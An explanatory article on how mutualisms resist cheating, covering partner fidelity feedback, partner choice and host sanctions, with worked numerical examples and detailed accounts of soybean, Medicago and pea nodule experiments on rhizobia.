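# How mutualisms resist cheating: partner fidelity feedback, partner choice and host sanctions, from root nodules to human-AI partnerships

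## Why mutualisms invite cheating, and three ways it is checked

A mutualism is a relationship between two species in which each does better than it would without the other. Most plants need fungi or bacteria at their roots to grow well and pollinators to reproduce. Coral reefs depend on polyps and algae living together, and nearly all animals seem to carry microbes that help them digest (Bshary and Bronstein, 2004, *Game Structures in Mutualistic Interactions*). In many mutualisms, one partner is much larger and houses or feeds the other. Biologists call the larger partner the host and the smaller ones its symbionts. A host usually has many symbionts. A soybean plant, for example, hosts rhizobia, soil bacteria that live in small root organs called nodules and turn atmospheric nitrogen into a form the plant can use.

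Darwin already saw that mutualisms were awkward for his theory. Natural selection favours whatever raises an individual's own reproduction, but helping another species often leaves fewer resources for it. A bacterium that uses energy to fix nitrogen, for example, has less left for dividing. Within a species, much help of this kind goes to relatives, who carry the same genes, but a bacterium and a bean are too distantly related for that to explain it. Help between species therefore needs a special explanation when it reduces the helper's own reproduction, but not when it is a by-product, as when one microbe's waste happens to be another's food.

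Sharing a host makes the problem worse. Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues, in *Host sanctions and the legume-rhizobium mutualism*, ask why a symbiont should provide a costly service when the healthier host that results will also feed the symbiont's competitors. A small calculation shows how much this matters. The numbers are invented, for illustration only. Let helping cost a symbiont c, let the host return benefits worth b in all, and let f be the fraction of that return which reaches the helper. Helping pays when

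f × b > c.

If c = 0.2 and b = 0.6, a symbiont must recover more than a third of the return to gain from helping. A symbiont alone in its host recovers all of it and gains 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If ten symbionts share the return equally and only one helps, the helper recovers 0.06 and so loses 0.14, while the other nine gain 0.06 each. If all ten help, each nets 0.4, but any one of them could stop helping, still collect 0.54 from the work of the other nine, and lose nothing. Its descendants would then spread. If the host instead directs the whole return from each symbiont's work back to that symbiont, f is 1 again, and helping gains 0.4 even when many symbionts share the host.

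Benefits to the helper's relatives also count towards f. A strain that holds four of the ten places recovers 0.24 between its members and makes a small net gain; with three places it recovers 0.18 and makes no net gain. Foster and Kokko (2006) state in *Cheating can stabilize cooperation in mutualisms* that, in general, feedback through a partner favours helping only when enough of the benefit returns to the individual that started it, or to its relatives, before the partners separate. A later model, in *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes*, contains a formal counterpart of f. The feedback to a symbiont is Rbx + (1 − R)b̄x, where b is the symbiont's own level of cooperation, b̄ the average level in the host, x the value of cooperation to the host and R the relatedness among the symbionts. When R = 1, a symbiont's return depends on its own cooperation, but when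 R = 0 it depends on the average, which one bacterium among many barely changes.

In this literature, neither "cheating" nor "cooperation" implies intention. Bshary and Bronstein adopt an older definition in which an individual cheats if it provides less to its partner than the average member of its species. This includes individuals too weak to give more. It is better to call a partner a cheater only if it gives less than others of its kind and gains fitness by doing so, and to call one that gives little and gains nothing ineffective. Both leave the host worse off, but only cheaters gain an advantage that could let them displace more cooperative partners.

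### Three ways to make helping pay

Partner fidelity feedback means that helping pays because the partner's improved condition automatically returns benefits to the helper. The lone symbiont in the calculation is the simplest case. Mitochondria, the energy-producing bodies inside animal and plant cells, are the standard example, since they pass from mother to offspring and so their line shares the fate of the host's. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* takes up the case of a plant trading with a root fungus, and finds that one-to-one feedback can keep the trade stable with no other safeguard. One-to-one is the important condition, because the return then has nobody else to go to. (The vocabulary is not uniform. Khadempour, in *A new conceptual framework for host-microbe symbiosis*, uses "partner fidelity" for how much each partner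 relies on the relationship, which is a different matter.)

Feedback can also work in groups, provided that the groups differ in how many cooperators they contain. Cheaters gain share within every group, and cooperation survives only because groups with more cooperators grow faster. Shou (2015), in *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms*, gives a numerical example. Two groups have six members each, one with a single cooperator and the other with five. A cooperator leaves one offspring and enables every other member of its group to have one more; a cheater leaves two and helps nobody. After one generation, the cooperators' share falls from 1/6 to 1/16 in the first group and from 5/6 to 25/32 in the second. But the second group grows to 32 members and the first only to 16, so the cooperators' overall share rises from half to 26 of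 48, about 54 per cent. If each group had started with three cooperators, their overall share would have fallen to 18 of 48, or 37.5 per cent.

Under partner choice, an individual associates with better partners, either before or during the exchange. The chooser thereby directs the return to helpers, and many unrelated symbionts can live in one host without lowering f. In Foster and Kokko's model, where the symbionts in a host are unrelated, they evolve to cooperate only if hosts discriminate among them.

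In the same model, however, partner choice can undermine itself. Discriminating hosts weed out the poor symbionts, and once the symbionts are all alike, discriminating lowers a host's fitness without bringing any benefit. Hosts then evolve to stop discriminating, cheaters return, and in some of the simulations cooperation collapses permanently. A steady supply of bad partners prevented this. When newcomers from a more varied source population made up one in 100 of the symbionts each generation, choice and cooperation lasted; at one in 10,000 they rose and fell in cycles, and at one in 100,000 they disappeared. These thresholds depend on one set of assumed fitness losses and should not be applied to any real species. The logic still seems sound, and it means that the presence of cheaters is poor evidence that a mutualism is failing.

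Host sanctions are a host's responses to poor performance that lower the fitness of the partner responsible. Kiers and colleagues report that soybeans penalise rhizobia that fail to fix nitrogen. In the calculation, a sanction leaves the return from helping unchanged but subtracts a penalty p from the return of a symbiont that gives nothing. Helping is then the better strategy when f × b + p > c, and for one of ten equal sharers any penalty above 0.14 is enough.

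### Where the distinctions come from

Bull and Rice (1991), in *Distinguishing mechanisms for the evolution of co-operation*, made the first of these distinctions. Until then, most theorists had relied on the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round of that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Repetition changes this because a player can penalise a defector in the next round. Bull and Rice called this the partner-fidelity model and argued that it did not fit every case. Yuccas and figs seemed to interact only once with the insects that pollinate them. Cooperation could persist there if one side could reward cooperative partners more than uncooperative ones before any exploitation occurred. Bull and Rice called this partner choice.

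Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological markets*, asked what happens when the chooser has several candidates to compare. In a biological market, individuals trade goods or services and can compare and switch partners. In their imaginary example, a snake guards a nest in the desert, and a bird lays its own eggs there and shades the nest with its tail. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. Growing a tail reduces the number of eggs the bird can raise from six to five if the tail is short, and to three if it is long. If only one bird is available, the snake does better to accept it whatever its tail length, so the bird evolves a short tail.

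Adding a second bird changes the result. The snake takes the bird with the longer tail, or picks at random if the tails match. Two short-tailed birds can each expect half of six, minus one, which is two. A bird that grows a long tail against a short-tailed rival is certain to get the nest and nets three. Both birds therefore grow long tails and can expect zero. Neither gains by going back alone, since a short-tailed bird facing a long-tailed one loses the nest and is left with −1. The snake now has its six eggs because a second bird applied.

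Noë and Hammerstein deliberately left cheating out of this scenario to isolate the effect of supply and demand. They also assumed that neither side could take what it wanted by force. In their fuller model, with many traders on each side, what the scarcer class receives depends on how easily it can compare offers. If comparison is easy, selection pushes the abundant class towards valuable offers. If it is difficult, a second outcome is also stable, in which choosers accept nearly anything and get little.

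Sachs and colleagues (2004), in *The evolution of cooperation*, then grouped the existing explanations into three general models: reciprocation directed at those who give in return, genes shared with the recipient, and benefits that arise as by-products of selfish acts. They divided reciprocation into partner fidelity feedback and partner choice, and most later debate has been framed in these terms. They did not treat sanctions as a separate class, but they allowed partner choice to happen after partners have interacted as well as before, which would include a host cutting off a poor performer.

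### Why the classes overlap

A sanction can resemble partner choice made after the partnership begins. A plant that starves one nodule and feeds another ends the season associated mainly with its better bacteria, much as if it had admitted only those. Choice can also turn into partner fidelity feedback, because an animal that keeps returning to a good partner forms the kind of long association in which feedback operates. Archetti, Scheuring and colleagues (2011), in *Economic game theory for mutualism and cooperation*, widen choice to include screening, in which the host sets terms that only good partners benefit from accepting.

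Confusing feedback with punishment has caused more trouble. Harvard Gazette's *I'll get mine, Jack* (2010) presents the sceptical view that a host may treat a cheating symbiont as it would any other setback, such as infertile soil. A stretch of root that receives no nitrogen grows badly and has less sugar to pass on to whatever lives in it. An observer calls this a penalty for cheating, although the plant might do the same where no cheater had ever been.

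Calling feedback "automatic" or "passive" does not help much, as Shou shows with engineered yeast. One strain needs adenine and releases lysine. It grows among two others that need lysine, one of which supplies adenine in return while the other supplies nothing. Both can take up the lysine, so the first strain cannot choose between them. On a solid surface, the two cooperating strains still intermingle and pile up into tall mounds, leaving the cheater at the edges. When the experimenters kept stirring the cells, the cheater did better. This is a clear case of feedback, yet a determined critic could say that the cells "recognise" adenine through proteins in their membranes and "respond" by growing, which takes energy and many genes.

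Archetti and colleagues offered another test, in which a response specific to cheating counts as partner choice and a response to stress in general counts as partner fidelity feedback. Shou objects that evolution reuses existing mechanisms. Suppose a yucca drops flowers when moth larvae damage them too heavily, and also drops flowers that an experimenter has damaged with a tool. The second observation shows that a general stress response exists, but cheating moths might still trigger it in some additional way.

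She proposes asking at what level selection acts. An organism contains smaller units that can live or die separately, such as flowers, cells and mitochondria, and she calls any such unit an entity. Partner choice requires one cooperative entity to direct more benefit to cooperators than to cheaters even though the two are spatially equivalent, meaning that it would have treated them equally had they been identical. Partner fidelity feedback requires groups that differ by chance in their share of cooperators and that last long enough for cooperators to benefit from what they do. By these definitions, the yucca's dropped flower is an example of both mechanisms. The plant as a whole exercises partner choice, because it holds good and bad moth offspring and removes the bad. At the level of a single flower the mechanism is feedback, because the flower cannot discriminate among the larvae inside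 it and lives or dies with them. Both camps had described the event correctly, but counting it twice would be a mistake.

James Bull, who co-wrote the 1991 paper and was one of the journal's reviewers, gave a parallel case in which bacteria colonise separate patches of a root. Patches that receive nitrogen grow and feed their bacteria, and patches that receive none die. Each patch works by feedback, but the plant as a whole has rewarded its better bacteria. Bull thought the new definition of choice worked, but he found "entity" cryptic and noticed that feedback had no definition. He suggested adding one, even if it only said that feedback is everything except choice. When Shou did roughly that, Bull objected that a leftover category would include mechanisms nobody had yet discovered. She answered with the requirement of varying, lasting groups.

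Luke McNally, the other reviewer, asked whether the distinction was more than semantic and what experiment it would lead to. Shou replied that one could place partners of different quality at the same distance from the host, or mix them thoroughly, and see whether benefits still go to the better ones. To measure feedback, one would disable choice by mutation and compare how cooperators fare in structured and stirred settings. These tests are useful for microbes in a dish, but for figs and their wasps, McNally's example, she conceded that choice by the tree and feedback within the fig are the same thing, so no experiment of this kind could separate them. The criterion explains why careful people disagreed about yuccas and figs, but it does not establish how the trait they disagreed about came to exist.

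### What to look for

How well each check works depends partly on who can leave. Partner fidelity feedback is strongest when neither partner can, and symbionts inherited from a parent are the extreme case. Partner choice requires alternatives and a way to reach them, which inheritance removes. *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits* reports no known natural example of partner choice in a symbiosis that also relies on direct transmission from parent to offspring. In the model described in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, easy switching gives individuals less reason to protect the partner they have, so they help less when no one is watching. Sanctions matter most where partners are stuck with each other and one controls the supplies. A rooted plant, for example, cannot leave its bacteria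 but can stop feeding them. For this reason, Bshary and Bronstein record mobility, active choice and control over the interaction as separate features of a mutualism.

The response must also reach the individual responsible. If a plant grows better because of its rhizobia and leaks more sugar to all of them, f stays at one tenth in the calculation above. In *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, West, Kiers and colleagues (2002) modelled benefits of this general kind, including sugars that leak to related rhizobia in the nearby soil. They found that these benefits do not explain why rhizobia fix nitrogen, but that penalties aimed at particular nodules could. *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating* describes partner choice as relying on active mechanisms that an experiment could disable with a mutation or a drug, after which good and bad partners should fare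 alike.

Whether the response evolved for that purpose is much harder to observe. Any host that stops feeding unproductive tissue will penalise a cheater living there, and the penalty will deter cheating just as well whatever its origin. In *Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism*, Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2010) focus on whether hosts have evolved costly punishment of cheaters or only appear to have done so. The natural test is to compare a host's reaction to cheating with its reaction to the same loss from another cause. If the host reacted only to cheating, it would be hard to explain the reaction as a way of saving resources. Equal reactions would be weaker evidence against evolved punishment than they seem, if Shou is right that a response to cheaters would probably have evolved from an older response to stress.

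## Soybeans and nitrogen-fixing bacteria

Biologists first tested host sanctions experimentally in legumes, the family that includes beans, peas, clovers and lupines. An experimenter can stop the bacteria in a legume's roots from helping the plant without altering the bacteria, which is possible in few other mutualisms.

### From the soil into a nodule and back

Rhizobia fix nitrogen with nitrogenase, an enzyme that turns nitrogen gas into ammonia. In *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential of infecting rhizobia*, Underwood and Poole (2026) describe how the partnership forms in peas. Roots release compounds called flavonoids, and compatible rhizobia respond by producing nod factors, signal molecules that trigger nodule growth. Root hairs curl around the bacteria and trap them, and the bacteria then enter the plant's cells and change into bacteroids,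 the form that fixes nitrogen. The plant feeds them carbon, mostly as small organic acids, and takes up their ammonia. When the nodule ages and breaks down, rhizobia return to the soil.

A rhizobium benefits from the partnership by multiplying. A single cell that infects a root can have many millions of descendants in its nodule within a few weeks, according to Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025) in *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*. Fixing nitrogen for a whole plant takes far more energy than the bacteria would spend on their own needs.

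Cheating is easy because a rhizobium produces its nod factors, enters the root and gets its nodule before it has fixed any nitrogen. A strain with a broken nitrogenase gene can therefore still give all the right signals. Denison (2000), in *Legume Sanctions and the Evolution of Symbiotic Cooperation by Rhizobia*, started from the problem that legumes cannot consistently recognise parasitic rhizobia at the point of infection, so any check on them has to come later. The bacteria can also evolve faster than the plant, since they can divide every few hours while the plant usually has one generation a year. Strains that form nodules and then fix little or no nitrogen are common in some soils.

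Bacteroids in soybeans keep the ability to reproduce, but those in peas and *Medicago truncatula*, a small clover-like plant, swell and lose it permanently. In these two species, only the undifferentiated bacteria in the nodule, which never fixed any nitrogen, leave descendants.

### Why a response to whole nodules could work

Denison, and West and colleagues two years later, proposed that fixation pays because legumes supply more to nodules that fix more nitrogen.

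Sanctions against whole nodules work because the bacteria in a nodule are usually relatives. A nodule holds millions of bacteria, and no plant could detect the change in output caused by one idle cell. That cell would save the energy of fixing nitrogen and still receive its share of the supplies. But if one cell founded the nodule, all its descendants carry the same version of any gene that affects fixation. If the founder had a gene for idleness, the whole nodule is idle, and the plant's response affects every copy of that gene in it.

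With the invented numbers from the opening calculation, selection favors fixation only if relatedness inside the nodule is above one third. A nodule with a single founder has a relatedness of 1, well above this threshold, whereas a nodule full of unrelated strains would fall below it. Some nodules contain two strains, which weakens the mechanism by an amount that depends on how the plant treats each part of the nodule.

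In peas, the argument depends only on relatedness. A pea bacteroid leaves no descendants, so rewarding it cannot favour nitrogen fixation. Fixation can spread only if the nodule's undifferentiated bacteria leave more descendants because their sister cells fixed nitrogen, much as a sterile worker ant passes on her genes through the queen she feeds.

### Argon in place of nitrogen

Kiers and colleagues tested the proposal in 2003 on soybeans and a normally helpful strain of *Bradyrhizobium japonicum*. They replaced the air around the nodules with a mixture of 80% argon, an inert gas, and 20% oxygen, which removed nearly all the nitrogen but kept oxygen at its usual level.

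The argon mixture still contained about 0.03% nitrogen, so we can estimate how much fixation continued. Nitrogenase works at a rate roughly proportional to S / (S + K), where S is the concentration of nitrogen and K is the concentration at which the enzyme reaches half its top speed, about 3%. The enzyme runs at about 96% of top speed in air, where S is 80%, and at about 1% in the argon mixture. The bacteria were therefore supplying the plant with almost no nitrogen, although their genes had not changed.

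Using the gas was a stronger test than using a mutant strain. Mutants may differ from normal bacteria in how fast they grow or how well they infect roots, and these differences are hard to separate from the plant's response. With the gas, every comparison was between bacteria of the same strain. The experimenters could also let nodules form and start fixing nitrogen normally, then choose when and where fixation stopped.

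They began with whole plants, growing eleven pairs in sand with either air or the argon mixture. Three months after planting, the bacteria that could fix nitrogen were more numerous inside the nodules, on the root surface and in the sand. This is consistent with sanctions, but a soybean with no working nodules is short of nitrogen everywhere, and its bacteria might multiply less simply because their host is doing badly.

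Kiers and colleagues cut the root tips off seedlings so that each grew two similar root halves, then sealed the halves in separate chambers, one supplied with air and the other with argon. The same leaves fed both halves, so the plant's general health could not explain a difference between them. After five weeks, in twelve plants, nodules on the air side were heavier and contained more rhizobia, and more rhizobia had escaped into the nutrient solution on that side. Counts of rhizobia from the root surface showed no reliable difference.

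The half-root test leaves another explanation open, because the roots also grew better on the side with nitrogen, which may have helped their nodules. In the final experiment, the team therefore picked two nodules of equal size on one plant and enclosed each in a chamber two centimetres across. They repeated this in six independent experiments. After ten days, the nodule in argon was lighter and held fewer rhizobia, even per gram of nodule.

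Over the whole series, blocking fixation cut the bacteria's reproductive success by about half. The disadvantage also persisted outside the nodule. When the team put bacteria from the half-root experiment into sterile sand, those that had fixed nitrogen survived better over five months.

Another possible explanation is that the rhizobia in argon were short of nitrogen, which they need to build new cells. Kiers and colleagues estimated that bacteroids in a gram of dried nodule contain about 2.5 milligrams of nitrogen and fix about 2.6 milligrams an hour in air. At one per cent of that rate, they would fix about 6 milligrams in ten days, enough to triple their numbers. Nodules also import nitrogen from the rest of the plant. The estimate is rough, but the surplus is so large that a nitrogen shortage seems unlikely.

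The argon treatment does not fully reproduce cheating. Nitrogenase without nitrogen keeps consuming energy and makes hydrogen gas instead. The treated bacteria supplied no nitrogen but probably saved little energy, which makes them ineffective partners rather than cheaters. A mutant that shut down its nitrogenase altogether might have spare energy for growth and lose less than half of its reproduction. The experiment measures how the plant treats a useless nodule, not the net return from cheating, which could still be positive where sanctions are mild.

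### What the oxygen measurements show

Bacteroids need oxygen to release the energy for fixation, but free oxygen destroys nitrogenase. Nodules contain leghaemoglobin, which carries oxygen to the bacteroids while keeping the free concentration low. It is related to the red pigment in blood and gives working nodules their pink colour. *Dissecting the Functional Interplay Between Heme Oxygenase LjHO1 and Leghemoglobins in Lotus japonicus Nodules* reports that it makes up a quarter or more of all soluble protein in a mature nodule. The plant can also limit the bacteria's oxygen by adjusting a barrier in the nodule's outer tissue that lets in more or less gas.

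Leghaemoglobin changes colour when it binds oxygen, so Kiers and colleagues could track the oxygen inside a living nodule by shining light through the nodule. They switched the surrounding gas between high and zero oxygen, and calculated the permeability of the barrier from how fast the pigment bound oxygen and the nodule's rate of oxygen use from how fast the pigment released it. Within 48 hours of the switch to argon, non-fixing nodules had become less permeable and contained less oxygen than their controls.

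The oxygen level inside the nodule fell, which suggests that the plant had not severely cut its sugar supply. A sugar shortage severe enough to slow the nodule's respiration would have reduced its oxygen use, and the level inside would have risen. When the team supplied plenty of oxygen, the two kinds of nodule also respired at about the same rate, as expected if both still had fuel. However, the team compared only six pairs, so it could have missed a modest shortage of sugar.

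Earlier work had found that nodules become more permeable when the soil holds less nitrogen. The nodules in argon became less permeable, so Kiers and colleagues concluded that the plant was responding specifically to bacteria that stop fixing nitrogen, rather than to its nitrogen supply in general. The inference is reasonable, but the earlier finding concerned nitrogen in the soil, and a nodule that suddenly stops producing may set off a different local reaction without any special mechanism for detecting cheaters. Weyl and colleagues later argued that the legume data can be explained without evolved punishment.

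These measurements don't show that lack of oxygen caused the fall in reproduction. Oxygen and the number of bacteria both fell, but an earlier change in the nodule could have caused both. Settling the question would require keeping extra oxygen around a non-fixing nodule for the full ten days to see whether the bacteria recovered. The paper called reduced oxygen a possible mechanism, but in UC Davis' announcement, *Cooperation is a No-brainer for Symbiotic Bacteria*, Denison said that the plant applies its sanction by decreasing the oxygen supply. More than twenty years later, Chen and colleagues still regard the contributions of oxygen and carbon as unestablished.

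The evidence that plants sanction nodules by limiting carbon is stronger for peas than for soybeans. Underwood and Poole describe the sanction in peas as a cut in the carbon that reaches a poorly performing nodule, which then stays small. Different legumes may well limit different supplies to their nodules.

### Partial fixation and added nitrate

If a plant responded only to strains that fix no nitrogen, a cheater that fixed somewhat less than its neighbours could spread. Kiers, Rousseau and Denison (2006), in *Measured sanctions*, therefore set fixation at about 1, 17, 33, 50 and 100% of potential by adjusting the nitrogen in the gas. Nitrogenase is nearly saturated in air, so reducing fixation substantially takes drastic dilution. By the formula above, halving the normal rate requires lowering nitrogen from 80% to a little under 3%.

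The bacteria's fitness rose with the amount of nitrogen they fixed. The conference abstract *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* likewise reports partial sanctions in soybeans at intermediate rates of fixation. Sanctions therefore seem to vary in severity with how much nitrogen the bacteria fix.

How steeply supplies rise near full fixation matters more than whether the two are correlated. In the same invented example, full fixation uses 0.2 and supplies are worth up to 0.6. If supplies rise in proportion to fixation, a half-fixing strain receives 0.3, uses 0.1 and nets 0.2, while a full fixer nets 0.4. If the plant instead gives full supplies to any nodule working at half its potential or better, the half-fixing strain nets 0.5 and the full fixer still nets 0.4, so selection would push the bacteria down to half fixation and hold them there.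 A positive correlation across five levels of fixation is compatible with either pattern. Telling them apart would require comparing bacteria at, say, 80, 90 and 100%, where the difference in supplies may be hard to measure.

Sanctions also work only if the plant responds to how much nitrogen the bacteria supply. The same conference abstract describes rhizobia that interfere with ethylene, a plant hormone, and accumulate more resources in their nodules. If a strain can alter the host's metabolism in this way, its fitness no longer depends on how much it helps the plant, however finely graded the sanctions are.

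Kiers and colleagues also gave some plants nitrate, a form of nitrogen that roots can take up directly, and the sanctions became more severe. This makes sense because a plant with another source of nitrogen loses less by cutting back a mediocre nodule, which it might otherwise have to tolerate.

*How do less expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions* later reported nearly the opposite. Nodules of a mediocre strain and a more efficient one differed in size, but the difference disappeared when the plants received nitrate. This suggests that nitrate weakened sanctions while also reducing what the bacteria gained by cheating. The mediocre strain had been storing more PHB, a carbon reserve that bacteria can draw on later, and nitrate reduced that store. The two studies used different methods, since the first changed the gas around the nodules and the second compared strains. Nodule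 size is also only a proxy for the number of descendants. Together, the studies do not establish whether nitrate strengthens or weakens selection on rhizobia, so they do not support a rule that fertiliser makes legumes stricter.

### Withdrawing supplies or attacking the bacteria

A host can lower a symbiont's fitness by giving it less or by harming it. A plant that stops feeding a useless nodule saves resources, so it would benefit even if its response had no effect on the evolution of rhizobia. Harming rhizobia with antibacterial proteins uses up resources, so the plant needs some benefit in return.

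Chen and colleagues looked for signs of both in *Medicago truncatula*. They compared ordinary nodules with three kinds of failing ones. One group of plants hosted mutant bacteria without a working gene for part of nitrogenase, a second hosted normal bacteria in argon, and a third hosted normal bacteria but received heavy nitrogen fertiliser. The first two groups were short of nitrogen, while the third had plenty. A change found only in the first two may therefore be a symptom of nitrogen shortage, but a change common to all three probably has to do with closing the nodule down.

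In all three groups the nodules lost their pink colour as leghaemoglobin declined. The NCR peptides, short proteins that *Medicago* uses to turn its bacteria into bacteroids, also declined. In total, 176 plant proteins that are normally abundant in nodules became scarcer in most of the failing nodules. The bacteria made less nitrogenase and fewer of the enzymes that power it, but more of the proteins they use for swimming and dividing as free-living cells.

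Several results suggest that the plant reduced the bacteria's supplies. Less leghaemoglobin probably means less oxygen for the bacteroids. Sugars such as sucrose were lower in all three groups, and so was succinate, an acid that bacteroids feed on, although its fall in the argon group could have been due to chance. Nodules with the mutant were full of starch, while healthy ones have only a narrow band of it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the plant was storing carbon instead of passing it on. But healthy nodules use starch to fuel fixation, so it could also have built up because these nodules were fixing no nitrogen. The low succinate fits the first explanation better, but neither observation measures how much carbon reached the bacteria.

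The nodules also showed many signs of attack. Another 117 proteins that are usually scarce in nodules became more abundant, including some that plants make to fight disease. RIN4, a protein that regulates immunity, gained a chemical tag at a site where the same tag makes another plant, *Arabidopsis*, resistant to infection. Chen and colleagues conclude that the host directly attacks bacteria that do not fix nitrogen. But when they stained nodules with one dye that enters every cell and another that enters only cells with damaged membranes, they found most of the bacteria alive. They suggest that the bacteria's own stress responses protect them.

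It seems at least as likely that when a nodule stops functioning, its defences simply return to the level of the surrounding root. Healthy nodules keep their defences lower than ordinary roots do, because otherwise they could not house bacteria. This rise could still harm the bacteria, but it need not have evolved as a response to cheaters. Disabling the defence genes and counting the surviving bacteria would test this directly.

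Pál, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse triggers, common outcome*, give a reason to doubt that attack is essential. They studied five *Medicago* mutants in which the plant was defective but the bacteria were normal. None could maintain fixation, and all their nodules aged early, with an increase in protein-digesting enzymes. The one disease-related gene they tested did not become more active. Chen and colleagues examined far more defence proteins, so the two results need not conflict, and both groups saw accelerated ageing. But the mutants show that a nodule can shut down without an obvious immune response, and that normal bacteria lose their place in the nodule when the defect is in the plant.

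The bacteria in the fertilised plants could fix nitrogen, but the plants did not need it. The nodules still lost leghaemoglobin and gained defence proteins, much as the others had. Chen and colleagues call all three responses sanctioning, a loose use of the word, since no partner had failed in the fertilised group. Researchers still do not know how the plant detects a lack of fixation. It may monitor glutamine, one of the first compounds it makes from the bacteria's ammonia. But glutamine was low in the non-fixing nodules and high in the fertilised ones, and both shut down, so a rule of closing any nodule that is low in glutamine cannot be the whole explanation.

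Evolution depends on how many descendants the bacteria leave, and the soybean experiments are still stronger evidence on this than the newer and much more detailed work on *Medicago*. Kiers and colleagues counted the rhizobia in soybeans, whose bacteroids can reproduce. Chen and colleagues measured the chemistry of *Medicago* nodules, where the bacteroids cannot reproduce, so starving or poisoning them changes the next generation only if their undifferentiated relatives suffer as well. In the failing nodules that Pál and colleagues examined, small undifferentiated bacteria took over as the bacteroids died, and by the twenty-first day they made up nearly the whole population in four of the five mutants. Those figures are proportions, so they do not show whether more or fewer of these bacteria would have reached the soil than from a healthy nodule.

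## Pea nodules shared by two strains

In the soybean experiments, a nodule's output was a fair guide to its bacteria because the argon stopped all of them from fixing nitrogen. When two strains share a nodule, its output is ambiguous. If the nodule delivers half the usual ammonia, both strains may be mediocre, or one may be producing all of it and the other none. A plant that responds only to the total will treat the two cases alike. This is a problem of attribution, or working out which partner produced a benefit or a failure.

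Mixed nodules are common. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* reports many of them in annual lupines in the field. In *Managing Friends and Foes*, Wendlandt, Basu and colleagues (2024) gave peas an even mixture of two strains and found both in about 15% of the nodules. That figure leaves out nodules founded by two cells of the same strain. If founders pair at random, half the pairs from an even mixture will be of the same strain, so perhaps 30% of the nodules had two founders. In soil with a dozen strains, most pairs of founders would be from different strains.

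### Sanctions that depend on the alternatives

Peas respond differently to different nodules on the same roots. Westhoek and colleagues showed in 2021 that this response is a conditional sanction, meaning that how the plant treats a strain depends on whether it also has a better one. They used a mutant strain that fixed nitrogen at about 30% of the normal rate, because intermediate strains are common in fields and strains that fix none are rare. When the only other strain on the roots fixed nothing, the mutant's nodules grew large and healthy. When the other strain was a good fixer, the mutant's nodules stayed small and white, and their carbon supply fell before any difference in size appeared.

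The plant could cut carbon to any nodule whose nitrogen output is low relative to the nitrogen level in the whole plant. This would be a simpler process than the one suggested when the University of Oxford's *Pea plants make smart investment decisions* (2021) describes the plant as weighing up its partners.

Underwood and Poole tested how far apart nodules can be for a pea to compare them. They divided each pea's roots between two pots, with a good strain in one pot and the intermediate mutant in the other. The mutant's nodules were about as small as when both pots contained both strains, with no detectable difference, so the pea seems to compare nodules across its whole root system.

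They also varied the ratio of the two strains from 1:9 to 9:1. Each strain occupied nodules in proportion to its numbers in the mixture, so the plant did not favour the better strain at entry. But the more nodules the intermediate strain occupied, the larger those nodules grew, and where it dominated, they were nearly as large as the good strain's. A plant with mostly mediocre nodules probably cannot meet its nitrogen needs if it starves those nodules. Poor strains can therefore escape sanctions by being common, which helps explain why sanctions have not eliminated them.

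A further strain, which fixed at about 67% of the full rate, also formed smaller nodules when the good strain was present. The soybean work had left open whether a plant might give full supplies to any nodule working at half its potential or better. Peas evidently do not, at least when they have something better. (The percentages are approximate. Underwood and Poole put the intermediate mutant at 43%, against the earlier 30%.)

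Underwood and Poole considered a simpler explanation, in which carbon flows to whichever nodules use the most of it. Fixation takes a lot of energy, so good fixers would draw more sugar without any sanction. They object that such a system would also reward strains that spend carbon on their own growth. This suggests the system would serve the plant badly, but it doesn't show that peas lack it. The argon experiment is stronger evidence against the simpler explanation, although it used soybeans rather than peas. Nitrogenase keeps using energy in argon, yet the soybeans still cut back those nodules.

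### Counting both strains in one nodule

Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, looked inside mixed nodules. They labelled three otherwise genetically identical strains with red or green fluorescent proteins: the good strain, the intermediate mutant and a mutant with no working nitrogenase. After 28 days they crushed the nodules and ran the contents through a flow cytometer, which records the size and colour of each cell as it passes through laser beams. Size separates the swollen bacteroids from the undifferentiated bacteria, and colour identifies the strain.

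In nodules with a single strain, sanctions reduced the number of bacteroids. The intermediate strain's nodules contained far fewer bacteroids when it competed with the good strain than when it competed with the non-fixer. The undifferentiated bacteria were also smaller, a known effect of starvation, but they were no fewer. So at 28 days, the sanction had not yet reduced the number of cells that can leave descendants. Westhoek and colleagues had found that viable bacteria become scarce in sanctioned nodules by day 56.

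The team paired the good strain with the non-fixer, the widest contrast available, and found 21 mixed nodules on seven plants. Each infected plant cell houses only one strain, and the strains occupy separate sectors of the nodule, so a plant could in principle starve some cells and spare others. If it did, the non-fixer would have fewer bacteroids than the good strain, and its undifferentiated bacteria would be smaller. Neither difference was statistically significant. The sample was small, and the difference in bacterial size came fairly close to the usual threshold, but it was only about a sixth of the difference between nodules that held only one strain or the other. Microscopy showed that when a mixed nodule broke down, the plant cells housing each strain burst at about the same time.

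The plants did respond to mixed nodules as a whole. On average, mixed nodules contained about 7.2 million fewer bacteroids than nodules of the good strain, and only about 0.7 million more than nodules of the non-fixer.

Despite equal treatment, the non-fixer had significantly more undifferentiated bacteria than the nitrogen-fixing strain in the same nodule. Underwood and colleagues suggest that fixing nitrogen may slow the division or spread of these cells, but the mechanism is unknown. If the surplus lasts until the nodule releases its bacteria, the non-fixer in a mixed nodule is a true cheater.

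### What a cheater gains by hiding

In the invented numbers from the opening calculation, fixation subtracts 0.2 from a strain's net benefit and full supplies add 0.6. If the plant supplies each nodule in proportion to its output, and a working strain and an idle one share a nodule equally, the output is half the maximum and each strain receives 0.3. The idle strain nets 0.3 and the working strain 0.1. Sharing helps the idle strain, which would have received nothing in a nodule of its own. It does better than the working strain beside it, but worse than working strains in unmixed nodules nearby, which net 0.4.

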